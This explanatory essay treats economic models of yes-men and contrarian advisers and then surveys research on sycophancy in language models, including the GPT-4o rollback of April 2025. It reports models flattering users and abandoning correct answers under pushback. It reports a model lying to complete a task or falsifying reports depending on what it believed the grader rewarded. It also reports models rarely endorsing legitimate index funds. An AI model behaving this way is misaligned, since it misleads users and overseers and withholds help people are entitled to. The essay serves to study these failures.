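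| Report she receives | Variance of her remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Best match to her view, with the hint | 0.48 |
| Honest estimate, with the hint | 0.36 |
| Honest estimate, without the hint | 0.33 |

The yes-man gives her only a seventh of the improvement she would get from an analyst who didn't know her view. Even an honest analyst is slightly less useful to her after hearing the hint, because part of the report is then an imprecise version of what she already thinks.

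The firm introduced the pay scheme to encourage research, but the overheard hint also removes most of the analyst's incentive to do it. Without the hint, research lowers the expected squared gap between his report and her reading from 2 to 1.5, while with the hint it lowers the gap only from 0.67 to 0.60.

### What the remedies cost

The manager can keep her opinion to herself until she has the forecast. In the example, she loses nothing by waiting, because she can add her own reading afterward. Anyone who relies on the forecast alone gets a less accurate one, with an error variance of 0.5 without the hint instead of 0.4 with an honest use of it. Lenders would have a similar problem if they withheld the contract price from appraisers but changed nothing else.

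Keeping quiet about her view also fails if the analyst can guess it another way. Without the hint, the two forecasts coincided only because he had no reason to think she was more optimistic than the evidence warranted. If everyone in the company knows that she loves Canada, he can slant the forecast without overhearing anything. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news outlets that similarly slant their reports toward what customers already believe, to build a reputation for quality.

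Their model also predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence of the truth. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that outlets have a stronger incentive to be truthful when the truth is more likely to come out later. The manager could likewise base the analyst's pay on the launch's actual profit, so that an honest forecast would pay best.

Outcomes have to count for a lot, though. If the bonus depends half on the actual profit and half on the manager's opinion, the analyst in the example still does best by forecasting a $10,000 profit. He forecasts a loss only if the outcome counts for more than two-thirds of the bonus. Outcomes can also take years to become known, and they partly reflect luck. If a gloomy forecast persuades the manager to cancel the launch, nobody learns what the profit would have been.

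A third option is to weaken the incentive. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms respond similarly to biased supervisors, by making pay less sensitive to performance and using bureaucratic rules to allocate rewards. Checking supervisors' decisions directly is difficult, partly because it can create yes-men.

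Weaker incentives reduce the analyst's effort. If flat pay led the analyst to do no research, the manager's error variance would be 0.50, slightly higher than with the yes-man. Prendergast also expects the desire to conform to lead to more centralized decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They show that an optimally designed "integrity contract" can secure both. The trade-off therefore depends on which contracts a firm can write and enforce. Such contracts are likely to be harder to write and enforce when rewards are informal, such as a supervisor's goodwill.

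Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that companies full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the serious problem is in government. Competition may well punish the worst cases. But in Prendergast's model, conformity arises from the firm's need to motivate its workers, so it can persist even in a company with the best available pay scheme. That company's rivals may face the same problem.

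### Advisers who disagree too much

Wanting to impress can also lead an adviser away from the expected answer. Suppose 60% of launches fail. Half the advisers know in advance which will fail, and the other half know only the 60% figure. The uninformed advisers should always predict failure. But if they all did, anyone who correctly predicted a success would have to be informed.

This tempts uninformed advisers to contradict the odds, even if everyone later sees the outcome. Observers give an adviser who correctly predicts failure a 50% chance of being informed, and one who correctly predicts success a 100% chance. Anyone who turns out wrong is exposed as uninformed. An uninformed adviser can therefore expect an average rating of 30% from predicting failure (0.6 × 50%) and 40% from predicting success (0.4 × 100%). The temptation shrinks as more uninformed advisers predict success, and the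 two choices become equally attractive when they do so 20% of the time, without any evidence.

The example requires advisers who know whether they are informed and who care more about looking competent than about being right. Judging them by outcomes doesn't solve the problem here, because a correct surprising answer earns more credit than a correct routine one. Paying them the same amount for every correct answer would solve it.

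Gilat Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004) finds that decision makers who care about their reputations behave similarly. They contradict public information too often, including other people's recommendations, and some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. Even advisers who care only about a good outcome, and not about their own careers, then bias their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to contradict them too often.

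*Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) models two experts who speak in turn. The second may copy the first to look smart. But Effinger and Polborn assume that a smart expert is most valuable when the other expert isn't smart. If that extra value is large enough, the second expert does better by disagreeing, since agreement could at best show that both are smart.

This kind of contrarianism also seems to occur outside the models. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* uses an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus. It finds a significant tendency to move away from the consensus. In the model from *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, however, decision makers are more likely to follow the crowd when experts' information is highly correlated, and less likely when they already have a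 high reputation.

An adviser may also distort advice to avoid looking biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. In the paper's model, the adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, and cares about her reputation only so that people will believe her next time.

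Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her analyst is a flatterer, who recommends every plan she likes. Otherwise he is honest and right 75% of the time. Half of the plans work. If an honest analyst always reports what he finds, the manager should draw these conclusions about him:

| Analyst's advice | How the plan would turn out | Chance that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Well | 43% |
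| Go ahead | Badly | 20% |
| Don't go ahead | Either way | 100% |

An honest analyst who recommends a good plan loses credibility even when the plan succeeds, because the manager reasonably suspects flattery. If the analyst cares enough about his future influence, he will become a contrarian and advise against plans he believes in.

Her suspicion also has benefits, since it can restrain real flatterers and helps her identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm. But when future decisions matter enough compared with the current one, the advice carries no information, because "no" is no longer a sign of honesty once honest analysts say it regardless of what they find.

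These results depend on the suspected bias being in one known direction. If the manager were equally worried about flatterers and habitual critics, the honest analyst could tell the truth in Morris's simple setting, which has two possible answers. With more answers available, Morris expects advice to cluster in the middle. The results also assume that the decision maker can't pay for accuracy and that the adviser can't prove what she found. If she could prove it, she could protect her reputation by being honest.

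In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) extend Morris's model and identify circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the politically incorrect side for the sake of their reputation.

### An adviser who starts from a different view

An adviser can disagree with the decision maker without trying to impress anyone. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but a different initial belief about the facts. It finds that this difference in belief is useful even if the adviser brings no special knowledge, because it gives the adviser a reason to look for evidence.

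Suppose the manager gives the launch a 60% chance of success and her analyst gives it 30%. He could run a market test that comes out positive for 80% of plans that would work and 20% of those that would fail. A positive result would raise her estimate to 86%, and a negative one would lower it to 27%. He thinks a positive result has only a 38% chance, so he expects the test to lower her estimate to about 49% on average, closer to his own. An analyst who shared her 60% estimate would expect no change on average, so he would have less reason to run the test.

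If the result is negative, the analyst will gladly show it to her. If it is positive, his own estimate rises to 63%, but showing her the result would raise hers to 86%, which he thinks is far too high. He may therefore prefer to say nothing and leave her estimate near 60%. The more an adviser disagrees with the person he advises, the harder he works to find evidence and the more selectively he discloses it.

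The manager can partly protect herself by treating the adviser's silence as a sign that he is hiding good news. This gives him another reason to search for evidence, because having none to show now counts against his side. Che and Kartik call this the motive to "avoid prejudice".

In this model, a decision maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one whose opinion differs at least somewhat from hers. She also has to make the decision herself, because an adviser who gets to decide no longer needs to persuade anyone and may not bother with the test. The benefit comes from a real difference in belief, so a devil's advocate who privately agrees with her would not provide it.

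### What carries over to a trained model

Prendergast's central assumption fits much of the training of AI assistants. People or a reward model score answers that they often cannot check, and the prompt may reveal which answer the user believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models both features by fitting the reward to human comparisons and treating each prompt as a possible statement of the user's position, true or false. But the person who scores an answer is often not the person who asked the question, so the user's remark works like the analyst's hint only to the extent that raters or the reward model tend to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

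Training can turn a language model into a yes-man even if the model has no goal of scoring highly and no information about who is scoring. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of an assistant that became too flattering.

Having a hint also makes a difference when a review determines the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a soccer referee who earns a reward for each call that a video review later confirms. If the review never errs, the referee does best by calling what he believes he saw. If its errors are random, honesty may still be the best policy. But if he learns what causes the errors, he may earn more by making calls that exploit them.

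Some trained models behave differently depending on how they believe they are scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same kind of training, giving each version two beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The belief hardly affected the early version's honesty but strongly affected the late version's, both in a coding task where it could break an explicit promise and in a task where it could falsify regulatory reports. These tests measured lying to complete a task rather than agreeing with a user, but they suggest that hiding the user's opinion may not be enough if a model has learned what graders reward.

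Pay and effort have looser counterparts in AI training. A developer can weaken the incentive by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior, but may lose some of the improvements the training was meant to produce.

Career concerns apply to AI assistants only by analogy. Developers may keep the versions of an assistant that people prefer, which can favor the same behavior that career concerns produce in human advisers. Training can also produce needless disagreement directly, without career concerns, if graders give extra credit for sounding independent. Morris's assumption of a known bias fits assistants well, because people who worry about sycophancy expect an assistant to err toward the user's preferred answer.

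Che and Kartik's argument applies less easily to AI assistants. A second assistant from another company may know different things, but Che and Kartik deliberately set that direct benefit aside. There is little reason to think the second assistant would search harder because it hoped to change the user's mind.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) applies this kind of theory to chatbots. A rater compares two answers, one from a system that has looked up the truth and one from a system that is guessing. Suppose the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the rater's own estimate can be off by up to 0.5. A guess of 0 will seem plausible to her half the time, and a guess of 1 only a quarter of the time. If she flips a coin whenever both answers seem plausible, the guessing system does best by always giving the safe answer, 0.

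The rater can remove this advantage by favoring the less expected answer when she can't otherwise choose, so she never has to choose an answer she finds less credible. In one version of the rule, a plausible guess of 0 wins 42% of the time and a plausible guess of 1 wins 83%. Overall, each guess wins about 21% of the time, so the guessing system gains nothing from giving the more expected answer, and the informed system does best by telling the truth.

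A rater who favored surprising answers even more strongly would encourage bold guesses instead of safe ones. Safe guesses also partly return in Hörner and Onuchic's model if one system starts with a better reputation. In RLHF, the two answers often come from the same model, so the rater may be comparing two guesses.

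## Language models told what the user believes or wants

Researchers can test a language model's independence more cleanly than a person's because they can ask the same model the same question many times, change one sentence about what the user thinks, and compare the replies.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short user biographies that stated political, philosophical or research views, then asked the models which side of a related question they supported. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) write that large models already tended to agree with the user after pretraining, the first stage of training, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

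Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked each assistant to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems, then repeated the request with a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments became more positive when the user said they liked the text and more negative when the user said they disliked it. The test measured how positive the comments were, so some of the shift may have been tact rather than a different assessment.

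The assistants also deferred to users on factual questions. When Sharma and colleagues responded to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from a user who said they were "really not sure" cut accuracy by up to 27%. Sharma and colleagues attributed this partly to human raters, who tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Many researchers came to explain sycophancy as an attempt to win approval.

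### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested that explanation on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion, and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make errors more likely, they chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

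Then they varied who endorsed the option. In some versions the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others the claim came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool.

Credible sources, such as textbooks, changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, which suggests that the models weren't only trying to please the user. Models also followed an unnamed source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user backed one wrong option and a credible source backed another, the models that changed their answers usually followed the source.

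Models still adopted an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. That difference is sycophancy under the comparison that Atwell and colleagues use. The rest of the shift toward the claim looks like a general tendency to treat claims in the prompt as evidence.

A model should sometimes switch to an answer that turns out to be false. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives its own answer an 80% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the others. A source that is right 90% of the time then names a different option. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, that option now has a 66% chance of being right, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the option has an 18% chance, and the model should keep its answer. A test that only counts changed answers would treat a switch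 in either case as the same failure.

### When the user cannot see the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models stop flattering users when the user won't see the answer. In one version of the test, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer.

The user's false claim shifted answers toward the wrong option by a similar amount in both versions. The models could answer questions about who would receive the reply, and they used that information in a separate points game where the best choice depended on it, so they had not simply missed the instructions.

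This is good evidence against the idea that a model works out the right answer and then hides it to win the user's approval. But it doesn't rule out approval as a cause during training, since a model that got high scores for agreeing could have learned a habit of agreeing that continues even when there is no user to please.

The test also changed the audience without changing the reward, since both versions told the model that only factual correctness counted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, so a fuller test would vary both the audience and the reward.

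### Resisting users and resisting good evidence

Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

These figures combine good and bad changes of answer, so they are not error rates. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Still, Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only deference to users, but part of the difference is that Opus 5 changes its answers less often, whoever makes the suggestion. It followed a trustworthy source only six percentage points more often than an unsupported user, although the source deserved much more weight.

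The same problem affected attempts to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues added instructions that warned models against deferring to the user but did not mention other sources. The models then followed both the user and trustworthy sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A developer who chose instructions only by how much they reduced deference to the user could end up with an assistant that ignores the manager's signed distributor contract as readily as her enthusiasm.

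### What happens inside the model

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked out 1,000 weights (internal numbers that training adjusts) in each model that seemed to support it. They then set these weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal. But the altered models also responded less to credible sources, even when those sources were correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights but not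 all of them, so it may be possible to reduce sycophancy without making models less responsive to credible sources.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, small components that move information from one part of a text to another. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, around layer 12. The model began retrieving an answer only at layer 17, so the opinion could bias what it retrieved.

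Chen and colleagues tested which attention heads carried the user's opinion. They took questions on which Llama always repeated the user's wrong answer, and replaced the output of certain heads with what those heads had produced when the user gave no opinion. Doing this for four of the model's 1,024 heads reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named the wrong answer or only described it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". But only four of the ten were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative. Several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting the user's. A remedy that targets stated opinions may therefore do little when the user only questions the answer. The evidence on this kind of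 pushback is thinner because one of the three models, Gemma-2-9B, changed its answer on only 0.8% of questions, which left too few cases to study.

### Pretraining or later training

Developers need to know which stage of training causes sycophancy. They can change the ratings if the cause is preference training, but if it comes earlier, they also need to change the text and example answers that the model learns from.

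In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models with published versions from each stage. They gave every version three tests. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Behavior | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
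| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Accommodates the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the rise in agreement with users' opinions and in accommodating advice came before preference training, while models became less likely to give way on facts. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the biggest rise in agreement with opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

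But human preferences may have influenced the models indirectly, because larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. Their models are also far smaller than the leading assistants.

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because they are measuring two different behaviors: deferring to a claim in the prompt, and dropping an answer when the user objects to it. They tested 13 model versions from five families.

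They also measured separately how firmly a model held its answer and how far a remark moved it. The "gap" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to the probability of the suggested one. The "push" is how much the remark shrinks that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

If a model gives its own answer 80% and the user's option 5%, the gap is ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8, so a remark that shifts the gap by 2 toward the user's option won't change the answer. The same remark would change the answer if the model started at 40% and 20%, where the gap is only 0.7. Training after pretraining made the typical lead of a model's answer over its nearest rival two to twenty times larger, without a matching improvement in accuracy. A trained assistant can therefore change its answers less often than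 the pretrained model while giving the user's remark just as much weight. The larger lead also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a source with a bad record, and later training mostly kept the order in which models ranked sources. The pretrained models usually kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason, but every later version dropped its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

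When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. A weak reason to doubt an answer should matter less when the answer is firm, so Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than updating on evidence. Qwen2.5 was the exception and usually kept its firmest answers, which suggests developers can train a model to behave like an assistant without making it give way so easily.

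The work on attention heads partly supports this account. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten main opinion heads were the same in Llama before and after it was trained as an assistant, but the strongest ones had more than twice the effect afterward. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often gave up correct answers, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' results. But the users in Yang and colleagues' test offered arguments and citations, so the test did not separate the effect of pushback from deference to a claim. The question is still open because Yao and colleagues cite another study in which small pretrained models dropped their answers about half the time when challenged without an argument.

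### Profiles and memory

Many assistants now store a user profile or details from earlier conversations, so a user's leaning can reach the model without appearing in the current question.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT account of the research, that the users' own conversations made four of the five models more agreeable. The models became more likely to echo users' political views only when they could infer those views, and users judged the inferences accurate about half the time.

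*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with invented users. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from particular users, designed to draw agreement from a model, and counted only agreement that the facts or context did not justify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user before the message raised this unjustified agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the increase came from the match between profile and message rather than the presence of personal details.

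A long conversation about science and math slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while a long personal conversation increased it, even when that conversation came from a different person. But Jain and Park found that some models became more agreeable after long conversations that contained no information about the user. The effect of length alone may depend on the model and the text.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how open the user sounded to disagreement. When given no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be less likely to correct the people who most need it.

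*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found large effects from adding memory systems to older models. On questions that contained factual errors related to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. After adjusting for length, the models gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved memories as to the question. Filtering and compressing the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalization worse.

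Researchers wrote the questions in these experiments to draw out distorted answers, so the results don't show how often memory distorts ordinary ones. They do suggest that opening a new conversation may not be enough to get a blind assessment. If the assistant's memory includes the fact that the furniture company's manager has been promoting the Canadian launch for months, she needs to turn memory off as well.

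### Investors keen on a fraudulent scheme

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, found that models did not give way to enthusiastic investors. The paper had predicted that they would, as some models do on exam questions. The experiment included 3,360 conversations with seven models about 12 investments, some legitimate, some risky and some fraudulent. In half of the conversations the investor asked for an honest assessment, and in the other half the investor was already keen. The experiment also had 1,201 people act as the adviser.

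The models' first warnings about the frauds were no weaker for keen investors than for neutral ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 4.64 for keen investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. This difference is too small to suggest that the models were disagreeing for show. Keen investors are also more likely to lose money, which is a legitimate reason to warn them more strongly.

The investor then pushed back, for example by claiming to have done research or saying that other people were investing. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on average, Llama's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. In one conversation, GPT-4o mini dropped its fraud warning and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. Models came to endorse the investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

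The human advisers endorsed 13% of the frauds when the investor was neutral and 14% when the investor was keen. The models endorsed none. The investor's enthusiasm made no significant difference to the humans either, so their main problem was failing to recognize fraud rather than deferring to the client.

Under pressure, between 16% and 26% of the human advisers reported holding back a warning, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had first asked. The rate for the models was at most 8%. But the human figures are uncertain. When a language model classified the advisers' written replies to keen investors, only 4% to 12% of the advisers were classified as holding back. More than a quarter gave replies too short or off-topic to classify.

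The experiment is also limited because it compared the models with members of the public rather than professional advisers, although most of these people rated well on financial literacy. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so the exact rankings are weak evidence about current assistants. Many of the frauds were easy to recognize because they involved mathematically impossible returns or had the structure of a known scam.

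An adviser who rarely endorses anything can more easily avoid endorsing fraud. The models endorsed legitimate choices, such as an S&P 500 index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the humans. The models almost never warned about these funds, so they could distinguish the funds from frauds, but someone who wanted a clear recommendation often would not have received one.

### Facts, clear harms and matters of judgment

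An exam-taker who says "I believe the answer is B" is making a claim about the question, and might be right. An investor's excitement about a fund that promises impossible returns gives a model almost no reason to think the fund is sound. Shapira and colleagues argue that models often yield because they give users' claims too much weight. If so, models would probably yield more to the exam-taker's claim than to the investor's excitement.

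Another reason, Powdthavee suggests, is that developers train models to put avoiding harm ahead of pleasing the user. A clear sign of fraud might activate that training. The experiment did not test this directly, and a model could also resist because it had learned to recognize common scams.

Some of the research on forensic experts found more sycophancy when the evidence was less clear. Powdthavee found that models' first warnings were weaker for subtler frauds, especially Gemini's, but pressure did not consistently weaken those warnings more than warnings about obvious frauds. This may be because even the subtler cases were frauds, whereas deciding whether a legal but ambitious business plan will work is a different kind of problem.

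On such questions, a model often has no firm answer, and researchers have no correct answer to compare its response with. Atwell and colleagues tried to get around this by checking whether models revised their judgments consistently. Northeastern University's *The AI industry has a problem* describes one of their scenarios, in which someone decides not to attend a close friend's wedding in another state. The researchers asked whether the decision was moral, then asked again with the user as the person who had made it. The four models they tested, all older ones, shifted too far toward the user's view.

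Tests may also disagree because the behaviors they measure, such as overrating a user's factual claims and overpraising the user's essay, have different causes. When Shapira and colleagues removed the weights that supported factual sycophancy, they found no consistent change in excessive praise or in validation of users' moral views. Their case against approval-seeking as an explanation therefore applies mainly to sycophancy about facts.

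The manager's question about Canada is a matter of judgment, so Sharma and colleagues' test of feedback on arguments is closer to her situation than the exam questions or the frauds. But that test is old and scored only how positive the comments were. An assistant could give a keen manager and a doubtful one reports with the same tone and conclusion, but mention the missing customs budget only to the doubtful one. A tester could catch this by reversing the user's leaning, as with AI agents that search, and comparing which weaknesses each report mentions and how much weight it gives them. The tester would need several reports for each leaning, because a model can write different reports in response to the same request.

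## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the new version was too sycophantic. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, during the withdrawal and a longer one on May 2.

### From release to rollback

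OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising them for nothing. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports this exchange.

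OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A sycophantic assistant can therefore be gloomy. If the furniture company's manager had been anxious about Canada, such an assistant might have told her that her fears were justified.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

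The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though the company described it as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

### A reward from users' ratings

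The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the candid answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. If ratings make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher. A company can therefore make a model more sycophantic without removing any of its safeguards.

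Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question, much as the supervisor in the yes-man model judges a report by her own view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A user with a mistaken belief may give a high rating to an answer that agrees with it because the answer sounds correct to them, even if they don't want flattery. An independent rater is less likely to share the mistake.

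### Good test results and a vague warning

OpenAI's offline tests, which check a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new model's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

But the A/B test was a poor check on this problem. It measured users' ratings, their choices between answers, and how they used ChatGPT. The added reward had trained the model to earn good ratings, so a good result might only have confirmed that the training had worked. The test couldn't show whether users liked the answers because they were better or because they were more flattering.

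OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but it is less certain how clearly they warned the company. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

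OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

### How training amplifies agreement

The GPT-4o update is one example of a more general mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes what happens when a user states or implies something false and the model can either endorse the claim or correct it. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the claim and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the answer's reward. In the idealized version of RLHF that the paper studies, training multiplies the weight of each answer by e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. The first theorem gives the resulting change in how often the model agrees:

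Change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

E and Cov are the average and covariance over the answers the model would have given before this training. The model agrees more often after training exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a larger average weight than correcting ones.

The second theorem covers light training, where β is small and the reward itself can replace the exponential. If agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones, light training makes the model agree more.

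Suppose the manager makes a false claim about Canadian customs rules, and a model would give these 100 answers:

| | High reward | Low reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Corrects her | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Agreeing answers are 40% of the total but 60% of those with a high reward. If training triples the weight of high-reward answers, the agreeing answers have a total weight of 30 × 3 + 10 = 100, and the correcting answers have 20 × 3 + 40 = 100, so agreement rises from 40% to 50%. Dividing the covariance (0.2) by the average weight (2), as in the formula, gives the same increase of 0.1. Stronger training would bring agreement closer to 60%.

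The same thing happens without further training if the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example, the answer kept agrees with the user 50% of the time when there are two to choose from and 57.5% of the time when there are four.

Training has less agreement to amplify in a model that rarely agrees in the first place. If 2% of the model's answers had agreed with the manager, with rewards split in the same proportions, tripling the weights would have raised this to only 3%.

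The average reward can be misleading when training is strong. For example, 4 of the 40 agreeing answers might be charming enough to get a reward of 3, while the other 36 get 0 and all 60 correcting answers get 0.5. Correcting answers have the higher average, so light training slightly reduces agreement. But at β = 1, the four charming answers gain so much weight that agreement rises to 54%. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only an early stage of training, would miss this increase.

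The paper tested how often rewards favor agreement in practice by using publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions on which the user was wrong. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The same training can therefore make a model more candid on some questions and more sycophantic on others, which may help explain why researchers disagree about whether preference training causes sycophancy.

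### What human raters prefer

If raters consistently preferred sycophantic answers, their choices would explain the biased rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three collections of human comparisons. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer for HH-RLHF, members of the public voted on answers for Chatbot Arena, and people in five countries compared answers for Community Alignment. The researchers then used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether its agreement was justified.

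| Share of comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the other answer agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

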